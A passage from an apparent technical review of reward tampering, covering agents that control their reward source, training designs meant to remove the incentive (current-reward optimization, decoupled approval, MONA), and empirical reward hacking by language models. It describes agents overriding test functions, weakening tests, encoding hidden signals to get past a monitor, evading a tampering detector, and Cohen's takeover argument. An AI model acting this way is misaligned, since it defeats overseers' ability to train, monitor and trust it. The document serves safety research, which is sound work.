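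The reward-maximizing agent's behaviour changes again if something in the environment can alter its code. Once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, the agent's main risk is being replaced with a different program. Ring and Orseau describe a special case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that sets the box's output to 0, and the optimal reward-maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still receive accurate information about the world alongside its fake reward, so it can detect threats.

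Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as it needs to be that the box exists. Everitt and colleagues similarly take the causal structure in their diagram as given. Neither paper explains why an agent would find out that it could control its own reward.

### Why an agent might test its reward

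In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to fill this gap by arguing that a sufficiently capable agent would investigate where its reward comes from, as part of planning well. Cohen explains the reasoning in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

He starts with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. This removes the problem of specifying what people want, because the number is correct by assumption. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Two hypotheses then explain all the rewards it has seen:

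- The *distal* model: the reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal* model: the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The two models make the same predictions about the past as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. They make different predictions about what would happen if someone held a paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Whether the agent would try this, and what would happen if it did, depends on six premises.

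**The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.** Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to guess what earns reward in each new game, test its guesses, and use what it has learned. He thinks much economically valuable work is similar. Someone who agrees with Turner could accept that the agent works out what counts as success in each game, but deny that it must care about reward for its own sake. Cohen's argument requires the agent to pursue whatever turns out to produce reward, but the agent's reason for doing so doesn't matter.

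**The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.** If it cares only about its next five rewards and considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other, it should not bother to test them. With a longer future and two plausible hypotheses, a cheap test is worthwhile. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability $p$, expects controlling the camera to add $g$ to its reward at each of $T$ later steps, and would lose $c$ by running the test. The test is worthwhile roughly when

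$$p \cdot g \cdot T > c.$$

With $p = 0.001$, $g = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the agent needs a future of more than 10,000 steps.

Cohen does not think that every capable agent has to plan this way. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent he designed with Hutter that judges each plan by the plausible model that predicts the least reward for it. If one plausible model predicts that taking over the camera would earn little because it would displease the operators, the agent expects at most that little from the plan and has no reason to try it. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that value such experiments, unless developers deliberately avoid building them.

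**The agent does not consider the distal model far more plausible from the start.** Whether this holds depends on the agent's task. Cohen's counterexample is a chess program. A model in which winning at chess brings reward is much simpler than one in which the program runs on a computer on Earth that records wins in memory, so a chess program would probably never give the second model much weight. But an agent that already needs a detailed understanding of computers and cameras for its work has to add very little to represent the proximal model.

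An interviewer asked whether trainers could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the trainers would need some physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He accepted that enough such complications might make the agent dismiss the proximal model, and said he would like people to investigate whether they would.

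**Testing the two models is easy.** A chess program has little opportunity to test them, because it can only move pieces. An agent with many possible actions in the real world can probably find an easy test, such as the one with the piece of paper. The reward would depend on the paper, which would contradict the distal model. From then on, the agent would act to control what the camera sees.

These four premises make up most of the argument that the agent would tamper, provided that it can cover the camera. The last two premises are about how far it would go. **If no theoretical argument rules out an intervention, an agent with enough possible actions can probably carry it out. And an advanced agent can probably beat weaker ones, including people, in any winnable contest.** Taping over a lens would be a poor long-term plan if the operators could switch the agent off. The agent would do better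 to take control of anything that might ever interfere with the camera. Cohen points out that such an agent has no natural reason to stop, because lowering its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million is still an improvement. In an article for The Decoder, he and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

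The interviewers doubted that the agent would need to take over the world. They argued that if it were clever enough to defend a camera against everyone, it should find it easier to change its own code or the memory that holds its reward. Cohen answered that someone could shut the agent down the next day, so changing the memory would not secure its reward for long. He also thought that an agent already receiving the maximum reward would be reluctant to experiment on itself. One interviewer still expected the easier hack to come first. The interviewers' objection is a reasonable one to the claim that the agent would take over the world, but it is much weaker against the claim that the agent would tamper, because overwriting the memory that holds the reward is also tampering.

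### What the diagrams cannot settle

An arrow in a causal influence diagram means that one thing *can* depend on another, though the actual dependence might be zero or too small to matter. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that it is present. To show that it is present, someone has to fill in the numbers, as with the delay in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Showing that it is absent is only as reliable as the diagram. If an engineer leaves out an arrow because she mistakenly believes that a sandbox is secure, the diagram will wrongly rule out tampering.

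All these arguments also assume an agent that maximizes its observed reward, but trained systems may tamper more or less than the best plan would. Kim and colleagues' model sometimes weakened tests in its benchmark runs, even though editing them could not affect its score. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that agents whose reward depended on relieving internal needs relieved those needs and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal in every setting checked.

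Finally, Everitt and colleagues model *online* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns about its environment and its rewards while it is deployed. Developers often instead use *offline* schemes, which collect data in one phase and learn from it in another. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form, but leave the details to further work.

In the kind of training that Kim and colleagues used, the model acts in an environment where its edits could affect the tests, so it could have a way to tamper. But it cannot run Cohen's experiment of covering the camera and watching what happens to its reward within an episode, because the score arrives only after the episode ends.

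## Training designs that remove the incentive

Developers can try to stop tampering by putting the reward process out of the agent's reach, or by changing the training so that the agent would gain nothing from successful tampering. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. They therefore look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

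### Judging the future by the present reward function

At step $k$, a standard agent chooses actions to maximize

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step of the episode. The reward function in force at each future step scores the state at that step, so the agent can gain by changing later reward functions. *Current-reward optimization* changes the objective to

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

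In this design, the agent scores every future state with the reward function it has at step $k$. It might be better off with a different function, but it can't influence this one because the function was already in place when the agent chose its action. Schmidhuber proposed this design in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

The agent must be able to apply the reward function to situations that haven't happened. In the *Baba Is You* experiment, Everitt and colleagues did this by training separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds the agent could expect in the goal area. The current rule determined which estimate the agent maximized. They believe that developers could fairly easily convert most algorithms that plan with a model of the environment, but that algorithms without one may be harder to convert. The policy-gradient methods that developers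 use on language models usually work without a model of the environment.

If the reward function changes, the agent's goal changes with it. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then remove them to make room for diamonds. An agent can plan around such a change or ignore it, and Everitt and colleagues show that this makes a large difference. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks and the user can correct it. Using the same numbers as before, the three kinds of agent would predict these rewards per step:

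| What the agent does first | Standard agent | Current-reward agent that plans around its change of goal | Current-reward agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and the tiles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steps on the diamond tile | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Visits the user | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The agent in the third column predicts that stepping on the diamond tile would lead it to collect the diamond as well as the rocks. Its present reward function subtracts a point for the diamond, so its expected reward would be 1 instead of 2. Visiting the user would lead it to collect only the diamond, for an even lower reward. The agent therefore gathers rocks and avoids the user to protect its present reward function, which is still tampering. This design removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function but leaves an incentive to keep a wrong one.

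The agent in the last column plans as if it will go on gathering rocks whatever happens to its reward function. It sees no benefit in avoiding the user or visiting the tile, and either detour would take extra time. The direct route passes the user, who corrects the reward function. The agent then follows the corrected function and gathers diamonds. It would accept an accidental change just as readily, so the better design depends on whether designers care more about preventing accidents or being able to make corrections.

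The choice of learning algorithm may determine whether an agent takes changes to its goal into account, even if no one intends it to. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent later takes, may take such changes into account. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will always take the best action later, may ignore them.

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

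- It is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is *uninformative* about how the world works. This fails if the user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful, because the agent could make the change just to see the reaction.
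- It is *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a future step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward function in force then. Suppose the present function gave a bonus for every step at which the agent was running the latest version of its reward function. The agent could then earn the bonus by installing a new version itself.

The agent that ignores changes to its goal needs only the first and third assumptions, because it plans as if it will never see its later reward functions.

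### Learning what the user wants

A current-reward agent that accepts corrections doesn't prepare for them. It may spend an hour on a task the user is about to tell it to stop. *Uninfluenceable learning* lets an agent anticipate corrections without being able to steer them. The agent learns its reward function from the user, but its actions cannot change what it should expect to learn.

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the reward function that the user intends, $\Theta_*$, and treats everything the user does as evidence about it. The agent cannot tamper with $\Theta_*$ because no arrow leads from the agent's actions to $\Theta_*$. Under assumptions similar to the three above, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible.

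This approach requires the designer to tell the agent how to interpret the evidence. For example, the agent might start out thinking that the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If the designer says that users name the object they want 90% of the time, a request for diamonds raises the agent's confidence in diamonds from 50% to 90%. If the designer says 50%, the agent's confidence stays at 50%, so it ignores even a genuine correction. The agent can't check the designer's figure against experience because it never observes the intended reward. Designers could assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't hold for evidence that the agent has corrupted.

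A *counterfactual reward function* avoids this problem. The designers choose a safe policy that has little influence on the user, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become under that policy, and then maximizes that function without having to follow the policy itself. In the grid, it predicts that the user would have corrected the function, so it gathers diamonds. Changing its actual reward function has no effect on what would have happened under the safe policy.

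This requires the agent to learn how the user comes to make corrections, and that process must work the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the safe policy is to stand still and the agent starts breaking furniture, it could disregard the user's objection because the user would not have objected had it stood still.

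Both methods can require a lot of computation, and both give the agent a reason to seek information. Seeking information is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. They suggest that an agent with uninfluenceable learning also ignore future changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

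### Keeping the inputs honest

Current-reward optimization does not stop an agent from corrupting its reward function's inputs. If the current function counts the diamonds in a camera's image, it also rewards the agent for taping pictures of diamonds to the lens.

Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to base the reward on the full history of the agent's observations and actions, so the reward can depend on any actions that led to the false picture. If a fixed series of actions reliably does the task, the designers can reward only that series. In the partly visible version of the grid, that series is one step up, one step right, and then stopping. But designers who know the right actions in advance could program them directly, so the remedy is useful only if the reward function can identify success from many different histories.

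The second remedy, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on what the agent believes. An agent that has taped a picture over its camera should still be able to predict what it would see without the picture, so its internal model of the world should record where the real diamonds are. If the reward function uses this model instead of the camera image, the picture doesn't increase the agent's reward.

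The reward function then has to interpret the agent's model correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. An agent that accounts for this when planning may have an incentive to prevent changes to its model, even changes that would make it more accurate. The agent's observations also have to show, at least sometimes, whether it has made progress, because otherwise its beliefs won't reflect that progress.

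Each remedy protects only part of the reward process. A history-based reward function, for example, cannot penalize an agent that has already replaced it. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend combining designs, such as using the agent's beliefs as the input to current-reward optimization. They leave practical algorithms based on these principles for later work.

### Feedback on an action the agent may not take

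All the designs so far concern what an agent would plan to do given a particular objective. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) also studies how each training update changes the policy, which bears directly on whether training reinforces tampering.

In approval-based training, a supervisor gives *approval*, a number for how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. The agent doesn't have to plan for later rewards because the supervisor has already taken the future into account. But if an action corrupts the feedback on that same action, training can still reinforce the corruption.

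*Decoupled approval* separates the two. In each situation $s$, the training algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent executes one of them, $a$, and the supervisor rates the other, $k$. The update uses only the rated action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s).$$

Here $\tilde d$ is the feedback that arrives, which the executed action may have corrupted.

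Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the recorded rating. If the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, working receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so training reinforces tampering. Under decoupled approval, the supervisor rates an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. The agent therefore tampers half the time whichever action is being rated, which adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Working then receives an average of 6 and tampering 5, so training reinforces working.

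The general proof uses the same fact that makes a baseline harmless. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. Because $c$ depends on the executed action and not on the rated one, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\cdot 0.$$

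The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the gradient term averages to zero. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering, although the corruption still adds noise.

This method works only if tampering raises the feedback on every action equally. Uesato and colleagues say that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An agent might take what they call a *self-aggrandizing* action, which raises the feedback only for itself. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is very good behavior for an assistant. They suspect that the method could still work if such actions are rare enough, but do not prove it. The method also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate, but supervisors may find it harder to rate an action whose results they never see.

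### Tests with movable rewards

Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch, so researchers can't use them to test these ideas. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a three-dimensional environment without such a channel. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

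Uesato and colleagues tested their method in this environment on an apple-collecting task. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 points and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The agent can open the door by standing on a sensor. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The approval came from a neural network that they had already trained on the task with a secure reward.

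| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
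| Ordinary reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient reduced tampering to this level. For most methods, the figures are averages over only two training runs, but the rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs. The rate under ordinary reward varied more, by 20 points across three runs.

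Much of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. The ordinary agent used a form of Q-learning, and its tampering fell from 78% to 26% when approval replaced reward and the agent stopped planning for later steps. An approval agent usually collected apples until its route took it next to a block. It then picked up the block because that immediately raised the feedback, but it did not go looking for blocks. Decoupling roughly halved the remaining tampering for Q-learning and cut it by two thirds for the policy gradient.

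In the Q-learning version, the result also depended on a correction for how often the algorithm rates each action. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback function was the same. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the reward alone isn't enough to predict what an algorithm will optimize.

The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector was accurate on an ordinary tampering agent it had not seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The penalty left the incentive to tamper in place and rewarded the agent for finding ways to tamper that the detector missed.

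### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval in a similar way but do not decouple it. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary training, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, the agent chooses its action $a$ in situation $s_i$ to maximize only

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

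MONA targets tampering that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor at one step to collect extra reward at the next. Under MONA, disabling the sensor gets no credit for the later reward, so training reinforces it only if the overseer approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the present step. The agent still has an incentive to control the present approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

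One test of such a design uses a camera that the agent can block. The agent moves on a grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. The camera looks along the bottom row towards the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box adds 1 point, as much as the agent would lose over 100 steps, so blocking the camera raises its score whenever there is time to do it.

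An agent that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent optimized, longer horizons made blocking more likely but also tended to make the agent better at the task. Blocking began at longer horizons if the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. The difference between MONA and ordinary training also appeared when they used a neural network and a policy-gradient method, averaged over ten runs.

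To test whether MONA worked only because the agent never discovered that it could block the camera, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always did so. MONA trained the behaviour away and taught the agent to push in a single box, in about as many steps as learning this from scratch took. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces. However, the overseer in these experiments was unusually well informed, because its approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, with random noise added in some versions. Without any approval, the agent had to optimize further ahead before it could learn the task.

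They also tested a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. A second copy of the model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. This comes close to reward-function tampering, because the model's tests were part of its grader and the designers had assumed that they would represent the problem. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less observed reward overall but did better on separate, more thorough tests.

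The approval has to be independent of the actual outcome. In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan using only its summary. The applicant's nationality always predicted the answer that earned reward, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each summary by the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the frozen copy responded to. The model was still optimizing one step at a time, but the approval for each summary depended on the decision it led to.

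MONA's main limitation is that an agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can recognize. Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would probably not have learned AlphaGo's "Move 37", which puzzled experts until they saw how the game developed. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers.

### How current training compares

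Most of this work concerns other kinds of agent, so comparing these designs with current language model training takes some inference. An ordinary policy-gradient update uses whatever reward it receives, including a score from edited tests. The standard agent is in the same situation, because its later reward functions score its later states.

Some systems, such as those of Kim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, always score with the original tests, so the model gains nothing by editing its copy. This gives part of the benefit of current-reward optimization, but only as long as the model can't reach the copy used for scoring. A true current-reward agent would have no reason to edit the grader even if it could.

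In 2020, Kumar and colleagues accepted that careful isolation may sometimes make feedback secure, and they treated learning from previously collected data as another way to protect it. But they expected developers to alternate between collecting data and learning from it, which gives the agent new chances to influence the feedback. Training on batches of episodes, as Kim and colleagues do, fits this pattern.

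Scoring saved outputs with a frozen grader outside the workspace stops the model from changing the grader, but the model can still give it false inputs. The grader often has to run the model's program, so a fresh copy of METR's timing script would not necessarily have stopped o3 from interfering with the clock. A program could also still exit early in a clean sandbox, and a judging model with fixed weights can still score a false report as if it were true.

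Current training also has little in common with decoupled approval, because the model receives a score for the episode it carried out. Separate sandboxes may even strengthen the link between tampering and reward. If eight attempts shared a grader and one attempt added the same amount to all eight scores, subtracting the group average would remove the gain. When each attempt has its own tests, an attempt that successfully tampers raises only its own score and gets the full advantage over the other seven. Isolation is still worthwhile for security, but with it, keeping the tests inside each sandbox from counting toward the reward becomes more important.

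This training resembles MONA if a step is a whole repair episode, but not if it is a single command. Each episode gets its own score, so the update gives an action no credit for making later episodes easier. Within an episode, every token shares the final advantage, so a command that finds the test file gets credit for a later edit that produces a pass. To apply MONA within an episode, developers would have to approve each command without knowing whether the tests later passed. Scoring each step isn't enough. In the programming and loan experiments, ordinary training used the same step-by-step scores as MONA but still led to cheating, because it also passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

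Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They describe the usual practice as patching, in which developers change the reward after noticing bad behaviour, and they advise more monitoring before accepting MONA's drawbacks. Patching requires someone to notice the problem, which they expect to become much harder as models learn strategies that people do not understand.

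## What must hold for tampering to be reinforced

For training to reinforce tampering repeatedly, six conditions have to hold:

1. The model can reach the reward process.
2. It sometimes tries to tamper.
3. The attempt works.
4. The altered score reaches the training update.
5. That score beats the honest attempts in its group.
6. Tampering escapes filtering often enough.

Much of the evidence comes from one simple loophole. A model solves practice programming problems from the website LeetCode, and the grader checks its program by calling a function named `run_tests()`. If the model's answer defines its own function of that name, that function replaces the real tests. This is reward-function tampering because the model has changed the grader.

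### Access, attempts and success

Everitt and colleagues' rule for causal diagrams requires a path from the model's actions to the grader. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested the effect of closing that path during training. They trained two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with and without the ability to replace the tests. They then gave every model that ability and set it new problems. The models trained with access tampered in 99.9% and 78.9% of their answers, compared with 2.5% and 1.9% for those trained without it.

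The model must also use its access often enough for training to reinforce tampering. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems whose graders had 26 kinds of flaw. Each problem description included a hint from which the model could in principle work out the exploit. Alibaba's open Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests failed to catch.

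This doesn't seem to be because the models can't find the flaws. EleutherAI also fine-tuned a larger Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on worked examples of exploits, then tested them on kinds of exploit they had not seen. Both models found about 35% of these when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

Qwen models can learn to tamper under other circumstances. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that tampering became dominant in all ten runs when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on hard LeetCode problems with the `run_tests()` loophole. One likely reason for the difference, though nobody has tested it directly, is that the same trick works on every LeetCode problem, so a single success teaches the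 model something it can reuse on all the others. EleutherAI's 26 kinds of flaw required different tricks.

A model can "try" tampering without planning to. In later work, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and measured how often it used other kinds of exploit. At the start, it used them in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts. Soon afterwards, three of the four exploits found looked accidental, and the model's reasoning for those three contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Once exploits were common, only about 17% lacked such words in the reasoning.

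EleutherAI suggests that a training run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the model hacks rarely enough relative to the number of attempts in the run. In a run of 256,000 episodes, like that of Kim and colleagues, a constant rate of 1 in 4,000 would give training 64 chances to reinforce the behaviour, while a rate of 1 in 100 million would probably give it none. Such rates are hard to measure, and EleutherAI tried to estimate them by starting the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to exploits, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The first estimate was 3 in a billion, about 100,000 times too low, because the method was aimed at deliberate cheating and missed accidental exploits.

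A tampering attempt can also fail to earn much reward. In Wu and Tang's runs, the models often rewrote the tests from the first step, but they wrote real tests that their own programs could not pass. This earned them little, and within about ten steps they had mostly gone back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 steps, they began rewriting the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail, and tampering soon dominated. The same pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds. The early failures reduced tampering only temporarily because the models could still edit the tests.

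Finally, a false score matters to training only if training uses it, which is why o3's tampering in METR's tests could not reinforce itself.

### Competing with honest attempts

The advantage of a successful tampering attempt depends on how the rest of its group did. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a pass/fail task and one of them passes by tampering. If the other 15 fail, the average reward is 1/16, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the tampering attempt has an advantage of

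$$\frac{1-\tfrac{1}{16}}{0.242} \approx 3.9.$$

If eight of the others pass honestly, its advantage falls to about 0.9. If all 15 pass, it is zero.

If scarce honest reward leads models to tamper, they should tamper less on easier problems. When Wu and Tang replaced their medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them and never returned to tampering. The Llama model solved fewer and did return. In another test, they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Both models returned to tampering sooner as the limit fell from 50 to 10. This is stronger evidence that scarce honest reward matters, because the problems stayed the same.

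Wong and colleagues found a similar effect with more runs. On problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, tampering took over in every unmonitored run. With easier problems mixed in, the initial success rate was 49%, and tampering took over in 60% of runs and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier problems made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented tampering in some runs rather than only delaying it.

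### The payoff gap

A simple formula combines the success rate of honest work with the effect of a filter. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Let $h$ be the probability that an honest attempt passes, $d$ the probability that a filter detects tampering, and $c$ the penalty for a detected attempt, which then earns $-c$. If undetected tampering always works and the filter never flags honest attempts, the payoff gap is

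$$\Delta = (1-d) - dc - h.$$

Tampering pays when $\Delta$ is positive, or equivalently when

$$(1-d)-dc > h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d < \frac{1-h}{1+c}.$$

| Honest success rate $h$ | Penalty $c$ | Tampering pays while $d$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |

If an undetected attempt works only with probability $s$, the first term becomes $s(1-d)$. Restoring edited tests before scoring, as Kim and colleagues do, makes $s$ zero for that kind of tampering, so it cannot increase expected reward at any detection rate.

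Wong and colleagues give figures for checking this reasoning. Their model received 0.5 points for a program that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests. In one set of runs, a simulated monitor took 3 points from any answer it flagged. It was right 90% of the time, and its errors were random. A tampering answer therefore earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor flagged it, an average of 0.8. By the time tampering usually broke out, the model's honest attempts succeeded roughly 35% of the time, which gave them an average of about 1.25 points after false alarms. Wong and colleagues report that the models' performance after training with such monitors was in line with comparisons of this kind.

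That comparison averages over all problems, but training compares attempts at the same problem. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt is worth $0.2+3h$ points. This equals the 0.8 points for tampering when $h$ is 0.2, the average success rate before training. On any problem the model solves less often than that, tampering is worth more than an honest attempt, even though the monitor is right 90% of the time.

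The size of the penalty matters as well as the detection rate. Wong and colleagues also tried monitors with small penalties and monitors that flagged few answers, and neither reduced tampering. A penalty of 1.5 points, half the reward for passing, would leave a tampered answer with 2 points after it was caught. Honest attempts average 1.55 points when 35% of them succeed, so tampering would still earn more even if the monitor caught every case.

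Some developers drop flagged attempts from the update instead of penalizing them. This slows the growth of tampering, but undetected attempts still earn the full reward, which is more than the average honest attempt earns on any problem that the model sometimes fails. The inequality above therefore does not apply to this kind of filter, and no detection rate below 100% makes the payoff gap negative.

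### Very hard and impossible tasks

When honest attempts almost never pass, tampering can earn more reward on average even if a filter catches most of it. If honest attempts pass 2% of the time and caught tampering isn't penalized, the filter has to catch at least 98% of tampering to keep it from earning more than honest attempts. If the task is impossible to pass honestly, perhaps because its tests are faulty, tampering earns more as long as it has any chance of going undetected.

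Discarding groups with identical rewards, as Kim and colleagues do, removes impossible tasks only until one attempt tampers successfully. The rewards in that group then differ, so the algorithm keeps the group, and the tampering attempt gets the highest advantage possible in a group of that size. It is safer to check before training that an honest solution can pass.

Tasks can also be too easy, depending on how the reward is put together. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing for AI training, had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write short texts that met a list of requirements. The reward also included a bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The table shows how long the model took to use the word in half of its answers.

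| How the visible task was scored | Visible reward | Steps until half the answers used the word |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements together, pass or fail | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Average over all the requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread most slowly when the model could still make progress on the visible task. It spread more readily even under a requirement that ruled out the letter "v", and therefore the word itself, because that requirement also made the visible task harder.

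The easiest version favored the hidden word because the bonus came on top of the reward for the task. Once every answer met the requirement, their rewards differed only by the bonus. In an ordinary pass/fail task, tampering can earn no more than an honest pass, so it has no advantage when every attempt passes. The finding about tasks that are too easy therefore applies when tampering can raise the reward above what honest work earns. Using the word also doesn't interfere with a grader, and the experiment covers one small model.

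### How a rare habit grows

A positive payoff gap determines the direction of change but not its speed. The following is illustrative arithmetic about a very simple model. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions, tampering and honest work, and a single number $\theta$, called a logit, sets the probability of tampering:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

The model starts by tampering once in 4,000 attempts, and the payoff gap stays at $\Delta$. The expected reward rises with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$, so plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 1 changes $\theta$ at that rate. The probability $p$ itself changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, which gives

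$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2\Delta.$$

A small $p$ slows growth twice over, since the model rarely tries tampering and a given change in the logit hardly changes a small probability. The time to go from $p_0$ to one half is

$$t = \frac{1}{\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right],$$

or about $4{,}016/\Delta$ time units for $p_0 = 1/4{,}000$. Almost half of this time goes into the first doubling, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000. Going from 1% to 50% takes only about $108/\Delta$.

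*Natural gradient* is a method that scales each step by how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in the logit. This removes one factor of $p(1-p)$:

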